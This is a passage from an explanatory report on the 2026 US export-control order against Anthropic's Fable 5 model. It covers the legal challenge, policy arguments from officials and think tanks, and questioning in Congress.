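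Legion dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion might have tried to continue the case because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but courts are reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in force.

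### The arguments over the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the order as a last resort. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused because it put keeping the product on sale ahead of safety. Reports traced the warning about the safeguards to Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Kessler would not confirm this, but told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models.

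Anthropic disputes that officials genuinely asked it to cooperate. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, the company says they gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic called the response disproportionate and warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. But it wanted Congress to let the government block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

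Hoefer, a government relations strategist, saw a policy disagreement underlying the factual dispute. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same things, so restricting Fable 5 would deny an enemy very little. The government could answer that a model with a dangerous ability needs control regardless of what its competitors can do, because nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thought both positions were serious. The second is more convincing for published weights than for a hosted model, which Anthropic withdrew worldwide in one evening.

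Other critics focused on how the government had acted. The R Street Institute, a think tank, noted that an executive order earlier in June had set up voluntary reviews of advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing, but Lutnick then imposed it on one company. The institute also doubted that anyone could enforce the order as written, because an American could still ask the model a question and forward the answer to a foreigner, and anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

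Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, expected foreign customers to conclude that American models were unreliable and turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. They cited the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, so the release and advertising are better evidence of how competitors used the order in their marketing than of any lasting shift in customers. William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, raised a similar worry in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He recalled that strict controls on night-vision equipment and commercial satellites had encouraged other countries to develop their own. But he also thought uncontrolled access to AI was dangerous,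 and said he saw no clearly better choice.

### The response in Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the public process for emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a risk involving military intelligence, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order.

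Some members suspected the government's motives. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, contrasted the order with the administration's willingness to weaken other export controls and mentioned the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement.

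Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government had any power to make the next AI company come forward for a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already agreed in June, at the administration's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questioned how voluntary such reviews were after the order against Anthropic. A company that expects an is-informed letter has a strong reason to cooperate, even if it thinks a court would eventually find the letter unlawful.
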